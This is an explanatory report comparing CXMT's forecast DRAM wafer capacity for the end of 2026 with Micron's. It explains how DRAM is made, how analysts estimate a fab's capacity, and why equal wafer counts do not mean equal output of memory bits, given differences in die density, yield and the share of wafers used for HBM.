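# CXMT's DRAM capacity compared with Micron's: the July 2026 forecast

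## DRAM, how it is made and who makes it

In July 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM memory chips, would be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, some 25,000 fewer than its American rival Micron. China would become the world's second-largest DRAM producer in the coming years, behind South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

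DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of computers and phones. It holds the programs and data the processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. Permanent files are stored elsewhere, usually in NAND flash, another kind of chip.

### How a cell stores a bit

DRAM stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor and a transistor. The capacitor holds a small electric charge that represents a 1 or a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the bitline, a wire shared by all the cells in a column. To read a row, the chip switches on every transistor in the row at once. Each capacitor then slightly shifts the voltage on its bitline, and a sensor detects the shift.

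*Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) compares the capacitor to a bucket that holds electricity instead of water. Over the years, engineers have narrowed the bucket into the shape of an upright drinking straw, and a modern one stores only tens of thousands of electrons.

Reading a cell disturbs its charge, so the chip has to write the value back afterwards. The charge also leaks away when the cell isn't being read, so the system must keep refreshing every row by reading each value and rewriting it before it fades. This is why the memory is called "dynamic". According to *ColumnKeeper* (2026), each row usually needs refreshing every 32 milliseconds in DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, and every 64 milliseconds in the older DDR4. The controller spreads out the work. For DDR5, it typically sends a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds, or roughly 8,200 commands in each 32-millisecond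 window.

Refreshing uses energy, but DRAM is more compact than SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) explains that SRAM needs no refreshing but takes six transistors per bit, while DRAM takes one. DRAM's tall, narrow capacitors also make it impractical to build on the same chip as fast logic circuits, so specialist manufacturers make most DRAM in separate factories.

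### DDR, LPDDR and HBM

Several families of DRAM products use the same basic cell. DDR goes into servers and PCs, while LPDDR, the low-power version, goes mainly into phones. Both follow industry standards that leave makers little room to differentiate their products, so buyers can shop around and prices rise and fall with supply and demand. The industry therefore calls both commodity DRAM.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is for AI chips. A manufacturer stacks DRAM dies, commonly eight or twelve, and places the stack beside the processor so that the processor can get data quickly. HBM uses a lot of silicon for each bit. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that a wafer of commodity DRAM delivers more than three times as many bits as a comparable wafer of HBM.

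Servers account for 60% to 65% of demand in the DRAM market, according to Wang Yuqi, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, who expected their share to reach 70% by 2027 (Yicai, *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*, 2026).

### From wafer to module

A chip factory is called a fab. Its machines stand in a hall called a cleanroom, because dust ruins circuits this small. *How is Memory Made?* (Froelich, 2019) describes cleanrooms at Micron's plant in Boise, Idaho, with no more than one particle in a cubic foot of air; a clean modern hospital has about 10,000.

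Production begins with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. Modern DRAM fabs use 300 mm wafers, which the industry also calls 12-inch wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive liquid, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, wash away the exposed areas and etch the pattern into the material underneath. They repeat this for each of the chip's dozens of layers, and Micron counts more than a thousand processing and measuring steps in all. Manufacturers can't go back and fix a mistake, because later layers cover it.

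The finished wafer carries hundreds of identical rectangular chips, or dies. The manufacturer tests each one and records which ones work. A diamond saw then cuts the dies apart, and the defective ones are discarded. The working dies go into protective packages with electrical contacts and are tested again, including under deliberately stressful conditions to weed out chips that would soon fail. As SK hynix uses the industry's terms, the front end is building circuits on the wafer, and the back end is packaging and testing.

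For PCs and servers, a manufacturer then solders several packages onto a small circuit board to make a module, the stick of memory that slots into the machine, and tests that too. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, describes a desktop DDR5 module in *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*. The module has eight packages, each holding a single 16-gigabit die. Chipmakers measure capacity in bits, while computer shops use bytes, which are eight bits each, so each die holds 2 gigabytes and the module holds 16.

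### Wafer starts, nodes, bit density and yield

Citrini's forecast is in wafer starts per month (WSPM), the usual measure of a fab's capacity, which counts the wafers it can begin processing each month. According to Tom's Hardware, unofficial reports put each of CXMT's existing fabs at around 100,000 wafers a month, or about 3,300 a day. Makers don't always run their fabs close to capacity. Patel and colleagues put the industry's utilisation at roughly 95% in a strong boom and as low as 50% in a bad slump.

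A wafer start also doesn't measure how much memory the finished wafer will hold, which depends heavily on the node, or generation of manufacturing process. Chipmakers used to name nodes after the smallest feature on the chip, in nanometres. Below 20 nanometres, DRAM makers stopped giving exact figures and switched to 1x, 1y and 1z, each a little smaller than the one before. The next nodes are 1a, 1b and 1c, which Micron writes as 1α, 1β and 1γ. Micron's *1γ DRAM technology* gives a gain of more than 30% in bits per wafer from 1β to 1γ, the company's latest step. For Samsung, Patel and colleagues give a gain of about 70% across the two steps from 1a to 1c, assuming that the same share of chips works.

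CXMT numbers its own generations. Wang and colleagues expect most of its 2026 output to come from the fourth, G4, which they treat as equivalent to 1z. They treat the next, G5, as equivalent to 1a. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, also equates G4 with 1z, based on TechInsights' measurements of actual chips. G4's features measure 16 nanometres, against 12.5 to 13.1 on the 1b chips of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The labels are approximate because companies choose their own, and chips with the same label can differ somewhat, as those three companies' 1b chips do. Still, G4 is about three generations behind 1c, and G5 about two.

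Bit density, the amount of memory per unit of chip area, gives a more direct comparison. The G4 chip that Choe measured holds 16 gigabits in 67 square millimetres, or about 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. The leaders' 1b chips have densities between 0.43 and 0.45.

Growth in DRAM density has slowed. Patel and colleagues estimate that density has only about doubled over the past decade, whereas in the industry's best years it grew about a hundredfold in a decade. This probably helps a latecomer, since being a few generations behind is a much smaller disadvantage now than it would have been then.

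Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. For a mature process of the 1z generation, Wang and colleagues give 85% to 90% as the industry standard, and they suspect that CXMT's G4 still falls short of it. The four measures fit together in a simple product:

memory per month = wafers processed × dies per wafer × yield × memory per die

Just under 1,000 complete dies the size of CXMT's G4 chip fit on a 300 mm wafer. Rounding to 1,000 and assuming a yield of 85%, 850 dies work, and at 2 gigabytes each they provide 1,700 gigabytes of memory. A fab that processed 100,000 such wafers a month would produce 170 million gigabytes, or 0.17 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). At a yield of 60%, the same fab would have the same capacity in wafer starts but produce only 0.12 exabytes a month.

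### The makers

In the mid-1990s the world had about 20 significant DRAM suppliers. Price crashes drove most of them out, and four companies now account for nearly all sales. The market research firm Counterpoint Research put revenue shares in the third quarter of 2026 at 38% for Samsung and 29% for SK hynix, both South Korean, 21% for Micron, of the United States, and 9% for CXMT, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. CXMT's revenue was therefore less than half of Micron's, although Citrini forecast that CXMT would come close to matching Micron in wafers that year. Taiwan's Nanya, the next largest, had 2% of revenue in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

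Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together had 87% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint, and Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT alone shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025. Older descriptions of the industry tend to leave CXMT out. Fortune (2026) still credited the other three with about 95% of global DRAM production in June 2026, which looks out of date.

The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei, in eastern China, founded CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) in June 2016. The company released its first DDR4 chip in September 2019, which started a DRAM industry in mainland China, according to 中金公司's *上市保荐书* (2025), the listing document from the investment bank that sponsored its share sale. CXMT designs its memory, manufactures it in three 300 mm fabs in Hefei and Beijing, and sells it as wafers, chips or finished modules. LPDDR, its phone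 memory, brought in about 70% of its main business revenue in the first half of 2025, and DDR brought in most of the rest. Its shares began trading on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, in July 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026).

CXMT went public during a severe DRAM shortage caused by AI data centres, which need huge amounts of HBM for their AI chips and, increasingly, of commodity DRAM for the ordinary processors that work alongside them. New fabs take years to build, and Counterpoint expects that most of the major fabs now planned will start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网.

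## What the July 2026 forecast says and how it compares with other estimates

Citrini Research sells investment research by subscription, including ideas about which shares to buy. Its first *Semis Memo* (2026), which opened a series on chipmakers in January, mentions the firm's list of "26 Trades for 2026". The *Semis Memo* of May 2026 describes the approach, which is to find industries where forecasts still reflect old troubles and then work out whether demand from AI makes those forecasts too low. Two semiconductor analysts, Zephyr and Jukan, guide the series.

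Citrini's figures for CXMT's capacity, as reported by Tom's Hardware on 15 July 2026, were close to what others had already published. Wang and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, had released nearly identical figures on 23 June. A striking number from Citrini is worth checking against other estimates because the firm is paid to see what the market has missed.

DRAM capacity in thousand wafer starts per month:

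| Maker | Citrini, end of 2026 | Wang and colleagues, end of 2026 | Wang and colleagues, added during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 720 | 15 |
| SK hynix | 590 | 595 | 60 |
| Micron | 375 | 385 | 30 |
| CXMT | 350 | 350 | 85 |

CXMT ends the year about 7% behind Micron in Citrini's version and 9% behind, or 35,000 wafers a month, in the SemiAnalysis version. In both, CXMT stays fourth, with roughly half of Samsung's capacity. Micron's figure of 375,000 is also an outside estimate, although by August Tom's Hardware was describing it as Micron's target.

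The figure of 350,000 wafers a month covers only CXMT. Citrini counts another 50,000 for YMTC, a Chinese flash-memory maker that is moving into DRAM. Those wafers affect China's ranking among countries but not the comparison with Micron.

### How outsiders count wafers

Tom's Hardware describes Citrini's forecast as a bottom-up model, which estimates how many wafers each fab can process and adds up the results. A top-down model instead starts with the whole market and gives each company a share. Analysts have three main kinds of evidence for a fab's capacity, and each can mislead them in a different way.

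Cleanrooms are the easiest to count, because a fab is a huge building that takes a year or more to put up. An analyst who knows the floor area can work out roughly how many wafers the machines inside could handle. This is a maximum, and it can be far too high if the machines haven't been installed. JHICC has cleanroom space in Jinjiang for 120,000 wafers a month, and Swaysure has finished building a fab in Shenzhen for 140,000. Counting cleanrooms alone would credit these two smaller Chinese companies with 260,000 wafers a month, but Citrini's forecast includes none of that capacity for 2026. JHICC should receive machines for its first 60,000 wafers a month only around the end of the year.

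Machine deliveries are better evidence. Every layer of a chip has to pass through certain machines, above all the lithography machines that print the patterns, so their number limits the whole fab. Suppose, in round numbers, that a fab has 33 lithography machines, that each can expose 4,000 wafers a day, and that every wafer has to go through 40 times:

33 × 4,000 ÷ 40 = 3,300 wafers a day, or about 100,000 a month

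If the process really needs 50 passes, the same machines can handle only about 79,000 wafers a month. Outsiders often have to guess the number of passes, which depends on the manufacturing process. They can also mistakenly count machines that are still in crates, or attribute a delivery to the wrong fab.

Analysts who use company filings divide sales revenue by the average price to get the amount of memory sold, then divide that by the memory on each wafer to get the number of wafers. This avoids guessing what is inside the factory, but the result depends heavily on yield. The wafers in the earlier example each hold 1,000 dies of 2 gigabytes. A company that sold 0.36 exabytes of memory from such wafers in a month would have needed about 212,000 of them at a yield of 85%, or 300,000 at 60%. The estimate also lags behind production, because a wafer takes months to become a chip that is sold.

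CXMT disclosed little before it applied to list its shares, so its filings have been especially useful. The Shanghai exchange accepted the application in December 2025, and Wang and colleagues combine the documents that followed with their own model of the memory market. For instance, they use the breakdown of sales by product to estimate how CXMT divides its wafers between commodity DRAM and HBM.

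The filings also show that CXMT has only about 31% of the economic interest in Changxin Xinqiao, one of its main manufacturing subsidiaries, and 32% in another, Changxin Jidian Beijing. Through agreements with other shareholders, it controls roughly three-quarters of the votes in each, so it includes all of their results in its accounts. A capacity estimate that covers all of CXMT's fabs therefore includes many wafers from plants that mostly belong to other investors. Counting them is reasonable in a comparison of manufacturing, since CXMT runs the plants.

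Actual production should be close to capacity in 2026, so the distinction matters much less than it would in a slump. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that a source told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that CXMT's plants in Hefei and Beijing were already running at full capacity. Wang and colleagues assume that utilisation across the industry is in the high 90s (per cent).

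Citrini acknowledges that China is considerably harder to forecast than the established DRAM makers. State money and government-directed technology transfers push capacity up, while a limited supply of lithography machines holds it back. These uncertainties matter most for the later years. A July forecast for December covers only five months, and a fab needs time to install and tune its machines, so most of the equipment that will run in December was probably already in place or on order. For the end of 2026, measuring CXMT's current capacity is harder than predicting how much it will add by then.

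### The 720,000 error

CXMT's wafer production grew about sixfold between 2020 and the end of 2025. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) reports that the company could make 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and was making 720,000 a quarter, or 240,000 a month, by the end of 2025. The headline omits these units and so implies eighteenfold growth, an error that has been widely repeated.

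The mistake is easy to miss because 720,000 a month is a plausible figure for a DRAM maker. It is Citrini's estimate for Samsung, the largest in the world. A reader who believed the headline would conclude that CXMT had passed Micron long ago and caught up with Samsung.

TechSpot also gives CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026 as 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month. The upper number seems to be Citrini's estimate for Micron, mistakenly applied to CXMT. TweakTown separates the two companies' estimates and uses monthly figures throughout. In its figures, CXMT's capacity grows almost ninefold, from 40,000 wafer starts a month in 2020 to 350,000 by the end of 2026, compared with 375,000 for Micron.

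### Other estimates of CXMT's capacity

Estimates for 2025 and 2026 vary considerably, but much of the variation comes from their referring to different dates. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, put CXMT at 200,000 wafers a month in the first quarter of 2025. *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans*, a collection of figures on an investors' forum, lists two more estimates. The market research firm Omdia projected 2.73 million wafers for the whole of 2025, and DIGITIMES gave a figure of 280,000 a month by late 2025. A forum is a weak source, but these numbers fit the better-documented ones fairly well.

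CXMT in thousand wafers per month:

| Period | Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 200 | DIGITIMES | Monthly production |
| 2025 as a whole | about 228 | Omdia, in *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans* | Projected annual total, divided by 12 |
| End of 2025 | 240 | TechSpot | Quarterly production, divided by 3 |
| End of 2025 | 265 | Wang and colleagues | Capacity |
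| Late 2025 | 280 | DIGITIMES, in *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans* | Monthly figure |
| August 2026 | about 300 | Tom's Hardware | Three fabs at about 100 each |
| End of 2026 | 350 | Citrini; Wang and colleagues | Forecast capacity |

The investment bank Nomura also has CXMT at 280,000 at the end of 2025 and 350,000 a year later.

The August figure is compatible with Citrini's forecast, though perhaps a little low. It is 50,000 wafers lower than the forecast, but it refers to an earlier date. If CXMT started the year at 265,000 and expanded steadily to 350,000 by the end of it, it would have passed 300,000 around the end of May and reached about 315,000 by early August. The August figure is unofficial and approximate, at "around 100,000" for each of three fabs. Taken literally, it would require CXMT to add about 10,000 wafers a month in each of the last five months of the year,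 compared with about 7,000 a month at a steady pace.

A Korean newspaper report implies roughly the same total. According to Wccftech, MK reported that CXMT planned to devote 20% of its production, or about 60,000 wafers, to a type of HBM, which would put its total production at about 300,000 wafers.

The research firm Yole Group puts CXMT's share of the world's DRAM capacity at about 11.1%, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. This is lower than the 13% that Wang and colleagues give for 2025, and part of the difference may again be timing. If 265,000 wafers a month were 13% of the world total at the end of 2025, that total was about 2.04 million, and 11.1% of it would be roughly 226,000, which is very close to Omdia's average for 2025. Yole may be using an average for the year while SemiAnalysis uses the year-end figure, although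 the match could be a coincidence.

Some of the disagreements can't be explained this way. DIGITIMES estimated that CXMT produced an average of 100,000 wafers a month in early 2024. Hsiao's *China-based CXMT's aggressive production expansion may disrupt global DRAM market* gives Nomura's estimate for the first quarter of that year as 160,000. Nomura expected 200,000 by the end of 2024. A Korean report, copied to a defence forum by a user called Wrought in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, gives an Omdia total of 1.62 million wafers, apparently for 2024, or an average of 135,000 a month. DIGITIMES, Nomura and Omdia were estimating roughly the same thing, but Nomura's first-quarter figure is 60% above DIGITIMES's.

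Estimates for the bigger companies differ too. Contrary Research cites around 680,000 wafers a month for Samsung and 620,000 for SK hynix in February 2026. Subtracting the additions planned for 2026 from the SemiAnalysis forecasts gives 705,000 for Samsung and 535,000 for SK hynix at the end of 2025. The two SK hynix figures differ by up to 85,000 wafers a month, more than three times the gap Citrini forecasts between CXMT and Micron.

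This makes it hard to say which company will be ahead in December. If Citrini's forecast were 10% too high for CXMT and 10% too low for Micron, the real figures would be 315,000 and about 413,000, and CXMT would be 24% behind. If the errors were reversed, CXMT would be ahead, with 385,000 against about 338,000. A 10% error is modest in this field. The estimates support the claim that CXMT is approaching Micron's wafer capacity much better than they support any particular figure for the gap.

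### How independent the estimates are

TechSpot, TweakTown and Tom's Hardware all report Citrini's forecast of 350,000 wafers a month, so together they amount to one estimate. The figure also appears in the title of Li (2026), *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*. DIGITIMES published that article on 20 July, five days after the Tom's Hardware article and almost a month after the SemiAnalysis one.

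Capacity figures have spread like this before. Hsiao's 2024 article for DIGITIMES took its numbers from two Korean outlets, Newsis and Bloter, which were both citing the bank Nomura. A reader who saw all three articles could easily have mistaken them for independent estimates.

Of the remaining estimates, from Citrini, SemiAnalysis and Nomura, the first two agree closely. They have the same figures for CXMT and Samsung, and differ by less than 1% on SK hynix and less than 3% on Micron. Rounding explains some of this, since analysts usually give capacity to the nearest 5,000 or 10,000 wafers. But other estimates of SK hynix's capacity vary widely, so two models with entirely separate inputs would probably have differed more. The analysts may be relying on the same equipment data or industry contacts, or the later forecast may have drawn on the earlier one. Outsiders can't easily tell, because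 both firms sell the details to subscribers.

The figure of 350,000 could still be right. SemiAnalysis had the new filings, and the unofficial figure of 300,000 in August is roughly where CXMT should have been on its way to 350,000. But Citrini's forecast gives someone who read the SemiAnalysis article in June little reason to be more confident.

Earlier forecasts for CXMT have been both too high and too low. According to *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans*, TrendForce predicted in August 2024 that CXMT's wafer output in 2025 would come within 10% of Micron's. By SemiAnalysis's figures, CXMT ended 2025 with capacity for 265,000 wafers a month, 25% less than Micron's 355,000. TrendForce was therefore already forecasting near-parity two years ago, at least a year too early.

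Some other forecasts were probably too low. In April 2025, DIGITIMES cited forecasts that CXMT would reach 300,000 wafers a month by 2026, a level it has probably passed. Analysts also revised their views in opposite directions during 2025. The report that Wrought copied described CXMT's production as rising faster than expected. In May, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 11* (Hwang, 2025) cut Counterpoint's forecast for CXMT's 2025 production because CXMT was having trouble with high-k metal gates, a newer way of building transistors.

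### Year-end capacity and a year's production

Citrini's forecast is for the end of December. CXMT's capacity is growing faster than Micron's in 2026, so a year-end comparison favors CXMT more than one made earlier in the year would.

In SemiAnalysis's figures, CXMT's capacity grows over the year from 265,000 wafers a month to 350,000, and Micron's from 355,000 to 385,000. If both expand at a steady pace, CXMT would average about 308,000 wafers a month and Micron 370,000, which comes to about 3.7 million and 4.4 million wafers for the year. CXMT would end the year 9% behind Micron in monthly capacity, but its total capacity for the year would be 17% lower.

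Averaging also reconciles some of the estimates for 2025. A company that began the year at 200,000 wafers a month and finished at 265,000 would average about 233,000, close to Omdia's 228,000.

The wafers that CXMT starts in December won't add to its 2026 sales, because most of the memory from them will reach customers in 2027. Citrini's figure of 350,000 therefore reflects supply for 2027 and isn't directly comparable with CXMT's revenue or market share for 2026.

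*CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26, accelerates server memory* (Li, 2026) reports that in September CXMT expected memory supply to stay tight for the rest of 2026 and was adding capacity while upgrading its manufacturing processes. A newer process usually takes more steps, so when a fab switches over, the same machines can handle fewer wafers a month, though each wafer holds more memory. CXMT planned to spend RMB20.5 billion of the RMB29.5 billion it set out to raise in its share sale on upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology, according to Wang and colleagues. If the upgrades go well, CXMT could finish the year able to process fewer wafers a month than Citrini forecast and still be able to make more memory.

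## Why equal wafers do not mean equal memory

If Citrini's forecast is right, CXMT will end 2026 able to process 93% as many wafers as Micron but will probably make only 50% to 55% as much memory. Micron fits nearly twice as many chips of the same capacity on a wafer, and more of them probably work. This advantage is smaller because Micron uses many of its wafers for HBM, which takes far more silicon per bit. Neither company publishes how many bits it gets from a wafer, so an estimate has to start with the size of the chips.

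### Counting the dies

As in the earlier formula, the memory on a wafer is the number of dies times the memory per die times the yield. The count starts with gross dies, which are all the complete dies on the wafer, working or not. The usual estimate of their number is:

gross dies ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of a die. This overestimates the number of dies because they are rectangular and the wafer is round, so some would hang over the edge. The second term subtracts roughly that many, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

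A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm² and a circumference of 942 mm. The CXMT G4 die that Choe measured, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, has an area of 66.99 mm²:

70,686 ÷ 66.99 − 942 ÷ √133.98 = 1,055 − 81 = 974 dies

At 2 gigabytes a die, the wafer holds about 1.95 terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes) before any yield losses.

Choe also measured a 16-gigabit chip made on Micron's 1β node, with an area of 36.78 mm²:

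70,686 ÷ 36.78 − 942 ÷ √73.56 = 1,922 − 110 = 1,812 dies

That wafer holds about 3.6 terabytes, or 86% more than CXMT's.

Micron's chip is LPDDR5, for phones, and CXMT's is DDR5, but this makes little difference to the comparison. SK hynix's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip on the equivalent node measures 37.98 mm², which gives 1,753 dies per wafer, still 80% more than CXMT gets.

Another small error arises because TechInsights measures die area only to the die seal, a protective ring just inside the edge. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCDM-MA G3 8Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives both sizes for an older CXMT chip, whose full die is 0.09 mm longer on each side. If the newer chips have the same margin, CXMT's count falls to about 950 and Micron's to about 1,760. Both original estimates would then be 2% or 3% too high, but the ratio between them hardly changes.

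Micron's newest node, 1γ, is further ahead. TechInsights took apart a 1γ die from a server module for *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*, but only users of its platform can see the measurements. Micron says 1γ produces over 30% more bits per wafer than 1β, which implies at least 4.7 terabytes per wafer, about 2.4 times as much as a G4 wafer.

| | CXMT G4 | Micron 1β | Micron 1γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a 16-gigabit die | 66.99 mm² | 36.78 mm² | not public |
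| Gross dies per wafer | 974 | 1,812 | about 2,360 |
| Terabytes before yield losses | 1.95 | 3.62 | about 4.7 |
| Assumed yield | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Terabytes in working dies | 1.56 | 3.26 | about 4.2 |

The yields in the table are assumptions. CXMT's 80% is the middle of the 75% to 85% range that the bank Nomura uses in its model of the company, according to *CXMT Deep Dive*, an account of the bank's report by the investment newsletter 404kresearch. Wang and colleagues also suspect that G4's yield is still below the usual 85% to 90%, which is consistent with 80%. Micron's 90% is the top of that usual range. At these yields, a Micron 1β wafer provides 2.1 times as much working memory as a CXMT G4 wafer.

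Nomura describes a similar gap less precisely. According to 404kresearch, the bank says CXMT gets several hundred dies per wafer and the leading makers get more than 1,000. The table implies about 780 working dies per wafer for CXMT and 1,630 for Micron.

### Where the missing bits go

Most of the difference comes from CXMT's older node, but larger memory cells account for only part of the node's effect. According to Choe, a cell takes up 0.0020 square micrometres on CXMT's G4 node and 0.00133 on Micron's 1β. If cells filled the whole chip, Micron would fit 50% more bits than CXMT into the same area, but it fits 82% more.

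The rest of the gap comes from the circuits around the cells, which read them and move data on and off the chip. A 16-gigabit chip has about 17.2 billion cells. They cover about 34 mm² of CXMT's die, or 51% of its area, compared with 62% of Micron's die and 57% of SK hynix's DDR5 die, which is a closer match in product type. CXMT could therefore improve density somewhat by shrinking the surrounding circuits, even if it can't make the cells much smaller. High-k metal gates, the newer transistors that gave CXMT trouble in 2025, help shrink these circuits. Micron's *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* lists them among the ways the company reduced circuit area on its latest node.

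CXMT now fits much more memory on each wafer than it once did. Its first-generation DDR4 chip stored 8 gigabits in 79 mm², or only 0.8 terabytes per wafer before yield losses. A G4 wafer holds about 2.4 times as much. According to SemiWiki, CXMT made the cell 20% smaller between G3 and G4 and skipped a generation that its larger rivals had used. But those rivals had started mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 chips in 2021, about three years before CXMT's version appeared, and had moved to denser nodes by then.

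Large dies also tend to have lower yields. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per unit of area. At a defect density that would give Micron's 36.78 mm² die a 90% yield, CXMT's larger die would yield only about 83%. Actual DRAM yields are higher because makers include spare rows and columns of cells to replace faulty ones. Still, some of CXMT's lower yield may come from its larger dies rather than from dirtier or less skilful manufacturing.

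The evidence on CXMT's yields is indirect. Wang and colleagues infer from the company's weak profit margins in 2024 and 2025 that yields were low, and think they have improved since. Low margins can have other causes, such as low prices or heavy depreciation on new fabs. Yole Group, which took apart a CXMT DDR5 module, describes the company as prioritizing stable yields and higher capacity over short-term profit. That is consistent with yields that were not yet stable, but it doesn't show how low they were.

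CXMT also makes older G3 chips. An 8-gigabit G3 die measures 44.66 mm², so a G3 wafer holds about 1.5 terabytes before yield losses, 24% less than a G4 wafer. Most of CXMT's 2026 output should be G4. If a fifth of its wafers were still G3, the average wafer would hold 5% less than a G4 wafer, a much smaller difference than the gap between G4 and 1β.

Product names are a poor guide to this mix. CXMT has become the largest supplier of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, according to TrendForce's *CXMT*, but not all of these chips come from old production lines. CXMT now also makes a 16-gigabit LPDDR4X die on G4, which TechInsights examined in *CXMT CXDB6CCBM-MAA_die G4 16 Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) expects the newer types, LPDDR5 and DDR5, to approach 75% of CXMT's output as it expands, and the rest needn't all be on low-density wafers.

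A new node doesn't immediately bring more memory, because yields usually start low. In 404kresearch's example, a new process fits 30% more bits on each wafer, but yield falls from 85% to 70%, so working bits per wafer rise by only 7%. CXMT's next node is G5. Micron's equivalent step, from 1z to 1α, raised density by 28%. If G5 gave CXMT the same gain and G4's yield were 80%, G5 would need a yield of about 63% to match G4's working bits per wafer.

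Nomura tries to account for yield by converting capacity into "effective" wafers. 404kresearch reads the bank's charts as showing about 250,000 effective wafers a month for CXMT in 2026, compared with a year-end capacity of 350,000. The effective figure is lower because some lines start up during the year, utilisation is below 100% (95.73% in 2025, according to CXMT's prospectus) and some dies are defective. Comparing the 250,000 with Micron's 375,000 would adjust for CXMT's defective dies but not Micron's. An effective CXMT wafer also holds far fewer bits than an effective Micron wafer.

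### What HBM costs Micron

The calculation so far treats all of Micron's wafers as commodity DRAM, but many are for HBM. Accounting for this shifts the comparison in CXMT's favour.

Micron's operations chief said in June 2026 that HBM takes more than three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same amount of memory, which matches SemiAnalysis's estimate, and that the ratio rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). HBM needs the extra wafer area because of its speed. An HBM3E die can supply 256 gigabytes of data a second, while a DDR5 die supplies about 8. To make this possible, designers divide the die into many more banks, which are blocks of cells that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32. Every bank needs data paths and power, and the die also needs room for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect it to the rest of the stack. These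 details come from a talk by Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). He said that the penalty can't be removed without giving up performance.

CXMT has made very little HBM so far. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect it to use about 30,000 of 350,000 at the end of 2026.

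Micron doesn't publish how many wafers it uses for HBM, but SemiAnalysis's figures allow a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis puts CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers in 2025 at 1%. If CXMT's 5,000 wafers a month are 1%, the world total is 500,000 a month. The 1% is rounded, though, and if the true share were nearly 1.5%, the total would be about 330,000. If Micron has a fifth of the total, in line with its share of DRAM revenue, it would be using between 66,000 and 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, or 19% to 28% of its capacity at the end of 2025. A quarter is a reasonable middle figure for 2026, but it could easily be wrong by five percentage points in either direction.

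The following figures use Citrini's capacity forecasts for the end of 2026 and the G4 and 1β wafers from the earlier table. They assume that every HBM wafer holds a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer and that both companies run at full capacity.

| Monthly figures, end of 2026 | CXMT | Micron | CXMT relative to Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 350,000 | 375,000 | 93% |
| Memory if all wafers were commodity DRAM | 0.55 exabytes | 1.22 exabytes | 45% |
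| Memory with 30,000 and 94,000 wafers for HBM | 0.51 exabytes | 1.02 exabytes | 50% |

Accounting for HBM therefore raises CXMT's bit output relative to Micron's from 45% to about 50%. The figure is 48% if Micron uses 20% of its wafers for HBM, and 53% if it uses 30%. Even if Micron's HBM wafers produced no memory, CXMT's commodity DRAM output would be only 54% of Micron's. Micron would have to use almost 90% of its wafers for HBM for the two companies to produce the same number of bits.

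The assumed yields matter about as much. At a 70% yield, CXMT would make 44% as much memory as Micron. If it matched Micron's 90% yield, it would make 57%. It would still be far behind because density accounts for most of the gap.

These figures also leave out Micron's move to 1γ, which would further lower CXMT's output relative to Micron's. According to a forum reader's notes on Micron's September 2025 call, *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, most of the growth in the company's DRAM supply in its 2026 financial year was to come from that move, while 1β lines supported HBM. If half of Micron's wafers had the density of 1γ and half that of 1β, CXMT's output would be about 44% of Micron's. But Micron still makes some wafers on 1α, which is less dense than 1β, so the figures use 1β as a compromise average.

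### Checking against shares of the world's bits

Market share estimates can be used to test this result without measuring chips. If a company's share of the world's bits is smaller than its share of wafers, it gets less memory than average from each wafer.

CXMT accounted for 9% of bit shipments in 2025, while Wang and colleagues put its share of wafer capacity at about 13% in one passage and 11% in another. The higher figure may be for the end of the year and the lower one an average for the year. If so, the lower figure is the better one to compare with a year's shipments.

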